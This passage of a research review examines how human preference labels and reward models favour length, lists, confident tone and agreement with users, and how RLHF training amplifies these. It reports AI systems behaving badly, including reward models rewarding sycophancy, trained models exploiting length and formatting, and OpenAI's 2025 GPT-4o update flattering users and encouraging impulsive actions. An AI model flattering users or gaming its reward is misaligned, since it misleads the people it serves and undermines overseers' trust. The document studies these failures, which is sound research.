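The choice of prompts also favours general qualities. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, because correctness might dominate the labels there and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. One wrong number is most likely to decide the label on prompts like these, as in the oven example. The results therefore provide little evidence about how general qualities compare with decisive spans when an answer can be plainly wrong.

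### Preferences that reverse between datasets

The paper reports each effect as the difference in a response's win rate between pairs where it has more of a quality and pairs where its opponent has more. The researchers shuffled the order of the responses, so the two win rates should be about equally far from 50%, one above and one below. A 19-point difference therefore means that the response with more of the quality wins roughly 60% of the time against an opponent of the same length.

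| Dataset | Quality of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Approximate win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | Has headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 60% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 35% |
| Anthropic | Is uncertain or deflects the question | −14 | 43% |
| Anthropic | Gives advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 | 54% |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 | 55% |
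| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 43% |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 | 26% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 | 33% |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 | 54% |

Researchers had a language model check 10,000 response pairs from each dataset for the same twelve qualities. Across the datasets, people consistently preferred structured formatting and direct, on-topic answers, but most other preferences varied by dataset. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in Anthropic's data. An informal tone helped on LMArena, but in PRISM it hurt a response more than any of the other qualities.

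The sharpest conflict was over safety. Anthropic's annotators preferred responses that refused violent or illegal requests, while LMArena's voters disliked refusals more than any other trait identified. Many of the refused LMArena requests were for toxic or sexual content. A developer who mixes the two datasets therefore trains on partly contradictory labels.

A dataset can also reveal a preference only if its responses differ in the relevant way. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for responses with diverse values, and those responses differ more in topic. PRISM's annotators might appear to care mainly about tone just because the responses they saw varied in tone.

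The description of a feature can mislead too. Community Alignment's annotators probably rejected responses that mentioned sustainability because the topic was irrelevant, not because they don't care about the environment. In the published examples, users asked about outfits for a formal event, building a website and the growth of remote work, and the rejected responses brought up the environment anyway. Most of the annotators (75%) also described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues say that they can't be sure any of their features causes the choice, though a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it does.

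### Agreement with the user

An earlier regression used a fixed list of 23 qualities, such as truthfulness and empathy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset and mark, for each quality, whether one response had more of it or neither did. The regression on these marks correctly predicted the label for 71.3% of new pairs, close to the accuracy of a 52-billion-parameter reward model (about 72%).

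No single quality changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. But the effects add up, so if five qualities with effects that large all favoured the same response, the formula would give it a 77% chance of winning.

Whether a response matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the best predictors of the label, which the researchers took as evidence that the labels reward sycophancy. It remained among the top predictors when they varied the analysis, though not always first. Truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred.

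The result for agreement combines two features, one for views the user stated and one for views the user implied. Their estimated effects had the strongest correlation of any two features, at −0.3, meaning that when the estimate for one rose, the estimate for the other tended to fall. The regression couldn't separate their effects, so Sharma and colleagues reported the total. This is sensible, but it gives agreement an advantage in a ranking where other qualities have only one feature each.

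A bigger problem is that agreeing with the user can be either flattery or good service. If a user says they hate seafood, a recipe without fish matches their preferences and isn't sycophantic. The regression can't distinguish that recipe from a response that endorses a false belief.

Sharma and colleagues tested false beliefs separately, using 266 common misconceptions. Crowd workers without internet access compared a persuasive response that agreed with the misconception and a truthful one that explained the mistake. They usually preferred the truthful response, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Because the workers were judging someone else's belief, the experiment shows that good writing can lead people to prefer a false claim, but doesn't measure how much they like to hear that they are right.

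The two regressions give different estimates of how well a short list of features can predict Anthropic's labels. Sharma and colleagues' 23 qualities recovered nearly all of a reward model's advantage over guessing, while Movva and colleagues' features recovered 30%. The samples and measures differ, but the main reason is probably the features. For the 23 qualities, GPT-4 judged, among other things, which response was more truthful, which is close to judging which was better. Movva and colleagues' features came from an autoencoder that was given the responses but not the prompt. The high accuracy of the 23 qualities is therefore weak evidence that length, format and tone decide these labels, because some of the qualities depend on the content.

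### Two other ways to find the features

Two studies from 2025 also tried to find qualities automatically, and they differ mainly in whether the language model saw the label. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, had GPT-4o propose features by comparing each text with five others, then kept those that best helped a small Llama model reproduce the texts. The procedure used 1,000 preferred responses from each dataset and never compared them with the rejected ones. GPT-4 then scored responses on each feature, and a simple model predicted the labels from the scores:

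| Features | Accuracy on Anthropic's data | Accuracy on Reddit data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 written by experts | 68.9% | 65.9% |
| Top 5 found automatically | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| Top 14 found automatically | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| Top 50 found automatically | 68.1% | 67.9% |

The first five features provided about three quarters of the fifty features' improvement over guessing on Anthropic's data and two thirds on Reddit. This supports Movva and colleagues' finding that a short list of features can provide much of the predictive power, and shows that experts don't have to supply the list.

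Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) claim in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* that 21 categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences between people. They told GPT-4o which response had won each of 18,319 LMArena votes and asked it for the most likely stylistic reasons. GPT-4o gave 4,469 different reasons, which they merged into broader categories. The most common were clarity (48% of votes), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%), with conciseness at 15%.

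The 89% is the share of GPT-4o's reasons that fit the 21 categories. It doesn't measure how well the categories predict votes, or how people differ. GPT-4o was told which response had won, and because the categories include both thoroughness and conciseness, it could produce a reason for either result. A check with 50 people has the same weakness, because they also knew the winner. They picked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time, but in Wu's choice-blindness experiment, people sometimes gave specific reasons for a response they had rejected. A simple test would be to tell GPT-4o the wrong winner in half the pairs and see whether people found its reasons less convincing.

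Annotators' explanations are a slightly better check. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 explanations from Community Alignment with the features active in each pair. They found that 60% of the explanations mentioned at least one active feature, while 33% mentioned at least one of four random inactive features. The comparison didn't account for whether the annotator liked or disliked the quality, so it shows that the method often identifies qualities that annotators mention, though those qualities may not have determined their choices.

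### Style control on LMArena

LMArena ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to its votes, so a model could climb the ranking by writing longer answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from the research group that started the site, introduced a correction called style control. It adds four differences between the responses to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

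Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, and the z terms are the differences in length, lists, headers and bold text. Each difference is a share of the total, (A − B) / (A + B), which LMSYS then rescales. Before rescaling, 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33, so an extra 20 tokens matter more in short answers. The fitted coefficients were:

| Feature | Length and Markdown together | Markdown only | Length only |
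| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

If LMSYS scaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1, a response whose length advantage is one standard deviation above average would beat an equally strong model's response 56% of the time. The same advantage in lists would produce a win only 51% of the time. The coefficient for lists falls by almost three quarters when the formula also includes length, so much of the apparent preference for lists may be a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

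These format effects look much smaller than the 19 points that Movva and colleagues found on the same site, also after allowing for length. With a one-standard-deviation advantage in lists, headers and bold text together, the LMSYS formula gives a win rate of 52%, compared with roughly 60% in the other study. The two studies used different votes and measured format differently, but the results probably also differ because only LMSYS's formula includes the strength of each model. If better models also use more Markdown, a regression that leaves out which model wrote each response will include some of the effect of the model's other strengths in its estimate for formatting.

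Even so, style control moved some models a long way in the August 2024 ranking:

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Changes in rank exaggerate the effect because many models had nearly equal scores, so a small change in score can drop a model several places. Five models shared sixth place before the correction.

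The site, now run by the company Arena, still uses the same basic approach. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the rankings, fits the Bradley-Terry model and adds terms for the style-controlled versions. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company added two more terms in May 2026, when it began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons. These voters favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the model they had already been talking to. The changelog gives no coefficients for either effect. A rival ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, controls for length, Markdown and how long the response takes to load.

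### Length as a cue and length as a quality

LMSYS cautions that style control is observational, and that length may correlate with quality. For example, a response that explains its reasoning is longer and often better.

Suppose a user asks how to save energy at home, and annotators prefer the response with more useful tips. Each tip takes about 60 words, so the preferred response, with five tips, has 300 words, and the other, with three, has 180. The regression therefore gives length a positive coefficient, and adjusting for length lowers the score of the model that offered more tips, even though no annotator cared about length. The votes on this pair would be the same if annotators instead liked any long response.

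An experiment can separate the two explanations by varying length and content independently:

| | 180 words | 300 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three tips | Normal version | Same tips, padded |
| Five tips | Same tips as the long version, tightly written | Normal version |

Different annotators would compare each version with the same alternative response. If annotators favor length alone, the padded version should do as well as the 300-word version with five tips, and better than either short one. If they want completeness, both five-tip versions should beat both three-tip versions, and padding should add nothing. Both effects could also occur together, and the experiment would measure the size of each.

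This experiment would cost $1,560 to $15,600 with 390 labels per version, the number needed for the error-position test. Writing the responses would be the hard part, because a tightly written response may also be harder to read. Wu and Aji's experiment can't replace this one, because their short answers also contained less information.

LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and Markdown. The need for them has grown because, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, Arena has also ranked models since July 2026 using reward models based on its users' preferences. If those reward models have learned to favour length, they could carry that preference into the rankings without any new votes.

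Annotators can have a good reason to prefer a list. One Community Alignment annotator, who had asked about a cycling trip, explained that "the list format helps me better read and understand the route planned". But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

Researchers could test when a list is more useful by presenting the same sentences as a list and as paragraphs. One group would say which version it prefers, and another would use the response for a task, such as planning each day's ride. If people prefer lists only where lists help with the task, their preference reflects usefulness. If they prefer lists just as strongly for an argument whose steps depend on each other, and the bullet points make it harder to follow, they are treating the format as a sign of quality.

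### Whole-response qualities that take one glance or one sentence

Annotators may not need to read a whole response to notice a quality that is measured across all of it. They can see length, headings and bullet points before they start reading, and a refusal usually takes one sentence. In all three of Movva and colleagues' published examples on sustainability, the rejected response mentions the environment in its first sentence.

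The autoencoder can't show where in the text a quality appears, because it works from one set of numbers for the whole response. Refusing a request was the strongest predictor of the label on LMArena, and this could support either the general-qualities hypothesis or the few-spans hypothesis. To judge qualities such as thoroughness properly, annotators have to read further than they would to spot a refusal, though a long response may look thorough at a glance.

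Researchers could test how well a first glance predicts the label by replacing every letter in both responses with an "x", which leaves only length and layout. One group would guess the better response from these masked versions, and another would choose after reading the normal text. If the first group's guesses matched the second group's labels nearly as often as PreferRead's annotators matched each other, length and layout would be enough to predict most of what is predictable about the labels, even if the readers had chosen for other reasons.

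Tone needs a different test, because annotators have to read at least some of the text to notice it. Researchers could write a warm and a neutral version of a response, then swap only their first sentences. The first sentence would account for most of the effect of tone if neutral text with a warm first sentence won as often as the fully warm version, and warm text with a neutral first sentence had no advantage. If each warm passage added a little, the effect would come from the whole response. The two first sentences would have to contain the same information, because one that also answered the question could win for that reason alone.

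## What a reward model learns from these labels

Every annotator can see a bulleted list, but some stop reading before they reach an error in the last paragraph. A reward model's scores therefore depend both on how many annotators noticed a feature of a response and on how much it mattered to them.

### An error that most annotators miss

In a hypothetical example, two responses are equally good, except that one has a factual error near the end. Only 40% of annotators notice the error, and they choose the correct response 90% of the time. The other 60% choose at random. The correct response therefore wins 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66% of comparisons.

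In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap that predicts a win rate of P is log(P / (1 − P)). A 66% win rate gives a gap of 0.66 (the matching digits are a coincidence). The gap grows quickly as more annotators notice the error:

| Annotators who notice the error | Win rate of the correct response | Learned score gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 54% | 0.16 |
| 40% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 70% | 78% | 1.27 |
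| 100% | 90% | 2.20 |

Suppose that responses with a surface feature everyone can see, such as a bulleted list, win 65% of comparisons with otherwise equal responses. The reward model then learns to add 0.62 points for that feature, almost as much as it adds for getting the fact right.

The reward model already predicts the labels perfectly here, so more labels of the same kind wouldn't help. It can't distinguish a serious error that 40% of annotators notice from a small flaw that everyone notices but hardly minds. Random label reversals, like those in Wu's experiment, shrink every gap but keep the order, whereas missed errors shrink only the gap for accuracy, so the model gives accuracy less weight relative to bullet points.

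### What training does with the score

If score gaps are additive, a wrong response with two such features, say a list and a warm opening, scores 0.58 points higher than a plain correct one (0.62 + 0.62 − 0.66), so training would favour the wrong response.

A feature's effect on the trained model also depends on how easily the model can produce it. RLHF usually keeps the language model close to a reference copy, and a setting called β controls how closely. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of one kind of response against another by exp(reward gap / β). With β at 0.2, the odds of using a list rise 22-fold and the odds of getting the fact right rise 28-fold. If every annotator had noticed the error, the odds of getting the fact right would rise about 59,000-fold.

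Suppose the starting model uses lists in 10% of its responses but gets a difficult fact right in only 0.1%:

| | Before training | After training | After training, if everyone had noticed the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses a list | 10% | 71% | 71% |
| Gets the fact right | 0.1% | 2.7% | 98% |

The two qualities have nearly the same score, but the trained model mostly uses more lists. Real training would probably fall well short of 98% even with perfect annotators, because the model learns only from responses it writes, and only about one in a thousand of those would be correct.

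### Inherited, amplified and added biases

A reward model inherits a bias if it favours a feature about as much as annotators do. It amplifies the bias if it favours the feature more than they do, and adds a new bias if annotators don't favour the feature at all. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to have people and reward models evaluate the same pairs of responses. The two responses in each pair should differ in only one feature.

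Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran this kind of counterfactual test for length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They used 100 queries for each feature and had a language model write two versions of a response to each query, one with much more of the feature. Following the method in *RATE*, they rewrote both versions so that the two should differ only in that feature, and not in whether a model had rewritten them. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the preferences of four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges.

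The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. Across the five features, the presence of more of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences, but the opposite signs matter more, because they mean that people, on average, slightly preferred less of the features that the reward model favored.

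Reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the list pairs, because people liked the lists too. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people more than half the time. Reward models favoured sycophantic responses about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time, while the AI judges chose these responses 75–85% of the time.

These rates count which version scored higher and ignore by how much, so they can make a reward model appear to exaggerate a preference it has learned exactly. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of the two responses had a list, it won 65.5% of the time. A reward model that learned exactly this preference would score the list version 0.64 points higher in every pair that differed only in the list, so the test would record a 100% preference for lists. If three people each had a 65.5% chance of choosing the list,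 the majority would choose it in only about 73% of pairs.

A fairer test would convert each score gap into the probability that people prefer one response over the other, then compare it with the share of people who chose that response. Bharadwaj and colleagues don't seem to report this comparison.

This problem can't explain the results for jargon and vagueness. A model that had learned people's preferences exactly would always score the more popular version higher, so its scores shouldn't differ from the majority preference on more than half the pairs. The reward model therefore seems to have inherited its preference for lists from the labels, but to have amplified or added the preferences for jargon and vagueness.

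The reward models' preference for jargon could have several sources. In the training sample, responses with jargon won 54.4% of the time against responses without it. The paper calls these labels human, but AI models produced most of the labels in the Skywork collection, so the reward models may have learned this preference from an AI judge. Jargon may also often accompany expert content, in which case the reward models could have learned to score the vocabulary highly because the content was good. Finally, the test versions used more extreme jargon than ordinary responses usually do, such as "hemodynamic homeostasis" for "healthy blood pressure", so the reward models had little relevant training data.

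### Who would prefer "I am a woman"?

Another test points more clearly to the training data. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) added an identity statement, such as "I am a woman", to the start of a response. It trained reward models on several datasets, including the Reddit collection SHP, and checked whether the statement changed the models' preferences.

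For a model trained on a legal advice forum, a response that began with "I am a woman" scored higher than the same response without it 98.8% of the time. This rate doesn't measure the size of the score gap, but the gap was large enough that adding the statement only to the worse response in each pair lowered the model's accuracy from 79% to about 61%.

The researchers then tested the underlying language models before any preference training to find the source of the bias. These models had different biases. For example, one strongly preferred "I am white" to "I am hispanic", and another preferred the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, they all favoured "I am a woman" over the other gender options and "I am black" over the other racial ones. After training on Anthropic's data, they instead preferred responses with no identity statement. This is good evidence that the direction of the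 bias came from the preference data.

Nobody voted on the edited comments, so this result doesn't show that Reddit voters preferred answers from women. On the Reddit data, any identity statement did better than none, so the reward models may have learned partly that comments with personal details get more votes, but that wouldn't explain why "woman" beat "man". Finding out whether the reward models inherited this preference or added it would require people to judge the same edited pairs.

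### How training exploited length and lists

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traces a length preference from the labels to the trained language model. It uses three datasets: WebGPT, which has human labels; Stack, which has votes from technical question-and-answer sites; and RLCD, which has pairs of responses written by a language model, one meant to be better than the other.

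| Dataset | Longer response wins in the labels | Correlation between score and length | Average length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The researchers calculated the last column by comparing the rewards of similar-length responses from before and after training. In WebGPT, these rewards hardly rose, so nearly all of the overall increase came from writing longer responses.

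WebGPT's labels show the weakest preference for length, but its reward model's scores have the strongest correlation with length. A correlation measures how much of the variation in scores goes along with length, not how much scores rise with length, so the reward model may not have amplified the preference. It predicted only 61.5% of labels correctly, while always picking the longer response would get 55.7%. Because it had learned little else, even a small reward for length could explain most of the variation in its scores.

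The researchers also removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. For WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, which suggests the reward model had learned its length preference from the imbalance in the labels. But accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance. For RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so the imbalance can't have been the main source of the correlation. The reward model may have learned to favour something that longer responses usually contain, such as more detail.

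Longer responses might be better, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. To see how much length alone could achieve, they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training, although the AI judges that picked the winners may have favoured longer responses. The longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% of the time, even though those responses were longer still. Training for length therefore seems to have changed the responses in other ways too.

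In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) created a format bias on purpose. They removed every example with lists from a dataset of about 72,000 pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred lists 51% of the time, close to neutral. They then added about 500 pairs, only 0.7% of the data, in which a response with a list beat the same response without one. The preference for lists rose to 77.5%.

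Just 500 biased pairs can therefore create a clear preference for lists. However, these pairs all favoured lists, and the reward model was trained on no other examples of lists. In an ordinary dataset, where lists sometimes lose, the same pairs would probably have much less effect.

The experiment may also have produced an added bias. The reward model preferred bold text in 57.5% of 200 test pairs, even though its training data contained no bold text. That rate is only just outside the range expected from chance.

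Language models trained with these reward models used more bold text and lists, even when the reward model's training data had no examples of either. The increase was larger when the language model kept writing new responses for the reward model to score than when it trained on a fixed set. One round of writing and scoring new responses on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as fixed-set training on 60,000, and further rounds increased it. The reward model stayed the same throughout, so the bias grew during the language model's training.

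### Tests on newer reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 ranking. The test compared an incorrect answer to a school maths problem with two correct ones, a normal version of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. An older model ranked the correct answer higher more often when it was padded. Several newer models did so less often, and sometimes ranked the short incorrect answer above the padded correct one. A small Llama model wrote the padding, so part of this penalty would be fair if the padding introduced mistakes.

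One of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still gave higher scores to longer responses on RewardBench 2, with a correlation of 0.27. Both results can be true because the better responses in a normal dataset may also be longer.

The reward models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When only the correct answer had this opening, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The reward models could have learned this preference from human labels, since Hosking and colleagues found that annotators miss more errors in confident responses, but Fein and colleagues did not have people judge these pairs.

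For sycophancy, they used only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own. They then added a suggestion from the user and measured how often the reward model agreed with it:

| Reward model | Agrees with a correct suggestion | Agrees with a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 96% | 24% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89% | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84% | 43% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6% | 58% |
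| DeBERTa (older) | 60% | 63% |

Only part of this is deference to the user. DeBERTa switched away from the correct answer in 40% of cases even when the user had suggested it, so any extra text seems to have made its choices less stable. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost always kept the correct answer when the user supported it but often switched away from it when the user was wrong, which looks much more like sycophancy.

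The three Skywork models share a training process but start from different language models, so differences between annotators can't explain why the models' rates range from 24% to 43%. The starting model, including its size, must affect the strength of the bias. This is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' results if the preference data mostly determines the direction of a bias and the starting model affects its strength.

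Fein and colleagues also found weaker biases. The position of the correct answer in a list of options affected the scores, as did a response's similarity to the writing style of particular language models. The correlation with style averaged only about 0.1, although it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

### When a length penalty makes a model overconfident

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used Skywork-Llama-8B to train a small Llama model, and in some runs subtracted points for every 100 tokens. The penalty made responses shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

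Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The reward model gave lower scores to expressions of uncertainty in both cases, so a bias in the reward model doesn't always reach the trained model.

Lamparth and colleagues explain that training can no longer raise the score through length, so it does so through a related feature. A simpler explanation is that caveats and intermediate steps take up space, so a model penalized for length drops them first. Either way, the length penalty reduced accuracy.

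The paper also proves that no score on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that moves it elsewhere. After training, the language model writes different responses, and the moved bias may appear only in those. A reward model can therefore do well on a standard test and still give poor results when used to train a language model.

### Token attribution

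Counterfactual tests show how a reward model treats a feature across many pairs. Token attribution estimates which words affected the score of one response. The basic method is to remove a token, score the response again and measure the change.

Suppose the response "Set the oven to 177 °C" scores 2.0 points, and replacing "177" with a blank token lowers the score to 0.5, so the number has an influence of 1.5. Measuring the influence of every token in a 400-token response this way would take 400 extra scorings.

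Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use a shortcut they call P2T. Each token enters the reward model as an embedding (a list of numbers), and the gradient measures how fast the score changes as those numbers change slightly. P2T estimates a token's influence as:

influence ≈ gradient · (embedding of the token − embedding of the blank token)

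The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. One forward and one backward pass through the reward model produce estimates for every token.

The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate from the real token to the blank. Swapping a token is a large change, so the estimate can be quite wrong. Even exact removal can be misleading. If "177" also appears in the last line, removing either copy might barely change the score, and the number would look unimportant in the attribution.

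Wu and colleagues built P2T for reward models that score steps of reasoning, and used it to give more influential tokens more of the credit or blame for a step. A 7-billion-parameter maths model solved 28.8% of the problems in the 2024 AIME competition with ordinary training and 40.3% with P2T. But the method worked better when it ignored whether a token had raised or lowered the score. The gain therefore shows that the estimates of tokens' influence are useful for training, but is weaker evidence that they correctly explain the score.

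Different attribution methods can also give different results. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar formula to an AI judge's verdict, but compares each token with an embedding of zeros instead of a blank token. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) applies two older methods, SHAP and LIME, to a reward model's score for a response to someone who drinks to feel better. SHAP gives "alcohol" by far the most credit, at 0.72, followed by "mindfulness" at 0.29. LIME ranks "calm" first, slightly ahead of "alcohol".

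The word "alcohol" almost certainly isn't why the annotator chose that response, since the rejected response contained it too. Attribution shows what the reward model used, which can differ from what the annotator noticed. In the late-error example, a perfect attribution would give the wrong fact a 0.66-point penalty. This could look as if every annotator was mildly concerned, when 40% cared a lot and the rest didn't notice the error. Comparing attributions with the spans that annotators highlight would at least show how often they overlap.

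### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished because the updated model was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

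The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

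A fairly small change in the weights of the reward signals can reverse whether training encourages or discourages flattery. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal subtracts 1 point for flattery and user feedback adds 2. If user feedback has 20% of the weight, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.4 points. At 40%, flattery raises it by 0.2 points.

This is a case of a deployed model learning to please its users, but it is only indirect evidence about annotators. Users who give a thumbs-up are rating one response, often while seeking help with their own problem, whereas annotators compare two responses under written guidelines. OpenAI also published no figures separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

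OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before the update's release, but none of them specifically tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Trials like this measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they can share the bias of the feedback used in training. If users give flattering responses a thumbs-up, a more flattering model will look like an improvement. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

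## Ways to make labels and rewards reflect the whole response

In the late-error example, only 40% of annotators noticed a wrong fact near the end of a response, so the reward model learned too small a penalty for it. Developers can try to fix this by asking annotators for more than a choice between two responses, or by changing training. Collecting more from annotators usually costs more, but it can add evidence that an A/B label lacks, while changes to training mostly reuse the evidence already collected.

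### Checking that annotators read to the end

Labeling projects could ask annotators a question that only someone who has read the last part of a response can answer. Nobody seems to have tested this on preference labels, though it would take little time. If a question takes 30 seconds and follows one pair in ten, it adds an average of 3 seconds to a comparison that takes about seven minutes. The question should come after the choice, because asking it first would draw attention to one passage. Annotators wouldn't know which pairs had questions, so they would still have a reason to read everything. Mouse records could also help identify annotators who never scrolled to the end.

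Some existing attention checks catch annotators who click at random but can be passed by reading only the first sentence of each response. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper on the Community Alignment dataset, describes tests in which only one response is on topic. If the prompt asks for a school science essay, the other responses might be a joke, a recipe and some text about booking a cruise. These tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in the annotators' training phase, and the project removed more than 350 annotators who failed several quality checks. Moving the off-topic text to the last third of an otherwise good response would test whether annotators read that far.

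Other projects check annotators' written reasons. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset on how AI agents handle private information, annotators tick boxes for whether each response leaks something sensitive or leaves out something relevant. They then choose a response and explain why. A language model scores the explanation higher if it cites something specific from a response, and flags claims about content that isn't there. This could catch some invented reasons, but an explanation can count as specific even if it cites only one detail from the first paragraph.

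Getting annotators to read to the end may not be enough. De Langis and colleagues suggest that readers often form their judgement partway through the text. If so, they would read the rest with a favourite already in mind. Crowd workers in Wu and Aji's experiment also seem to have missed serious errors in answers of only 100 words.

### Checking facts separately

A more thorough approach is to have someone check each claim separately from the overall choice. Annotators who see one sentence at a time can't skip the ending, and a confident tone elsewhere in the response is less likely to influence them. The main drawback is the time this takes. A 300-word response has about 15 sentences, so at one minute per sentence, checking a pair would take half an hour, more than four times as long as an ordinary comparison.

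An AI checker could handle the easy sentences and leave the ones it is unsure about to people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studies this arrangement and points out that showing people the AI's verdict on the cases it is unsure about could make their ratings worse, because the AI is less accurate than they are on those cases. The search results and quotations the AI finds might still help raters.

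*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a lighter version. Its interface uses GPT-4 to split both responses into short claims, fades the claims that seem less relevant to the user's question, and links similar claims across the two responses. In the test, 160 people each judged five pairs with the interface and five as plain text. With the interface, 66.3% of choices matched the reference label, compared with 61.6% for plain text, and each choice took 18 seconds longer on average.

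The gain was about 38 more matches in 800 choices. The reference labels come from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, so a match means agreement with the original annotators, who may have skimmed too. The study used only ten pairs, so the gain might not carry over to other pairs.

The interface also changes what stands out, so if it fades an important caveat, annotators may miss it more often than they would in plain text. Shi and colleagues say their design isn't well suited to judging the coherence, tone or style of a whole text, so someone would have to judge those separately.

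After checking the claims, developers have to combine the results. *RLAIF-V* (2024), a method for models that describe images, turns each claim into a yes-or-no question for another model and counts the claims that fail. A simple count treats a wrong date and a dangerous instruction as equally bad. It also favours short responses, because they contain fewer claims.

### Changing the question or training annotators

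Developers could also teach annotators to judge differently. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a vehicle's short paths across a grid. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. People can judge a path by the points the vehicle collects or by the quality of its decisions, the same distinction as in Knox and colleagues' earlier example of the car and the brick wall.

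People trained in one of these standards made choices that fitted it significantly better than an untrained group's choices did, although each group had only ten people. Changing only the wording of the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" significantly shifted choices towards the points standard, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

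When people learned the decision standard in one game and then judged paths in another, the training no longer had a significant effect on their choices, perhaps because they were tired. People trained in the points standard did follow it, but their choices produced worse reward functions than the untrained group's. Annotators can therefore follow a developer's instructions and still provide less useful labels.

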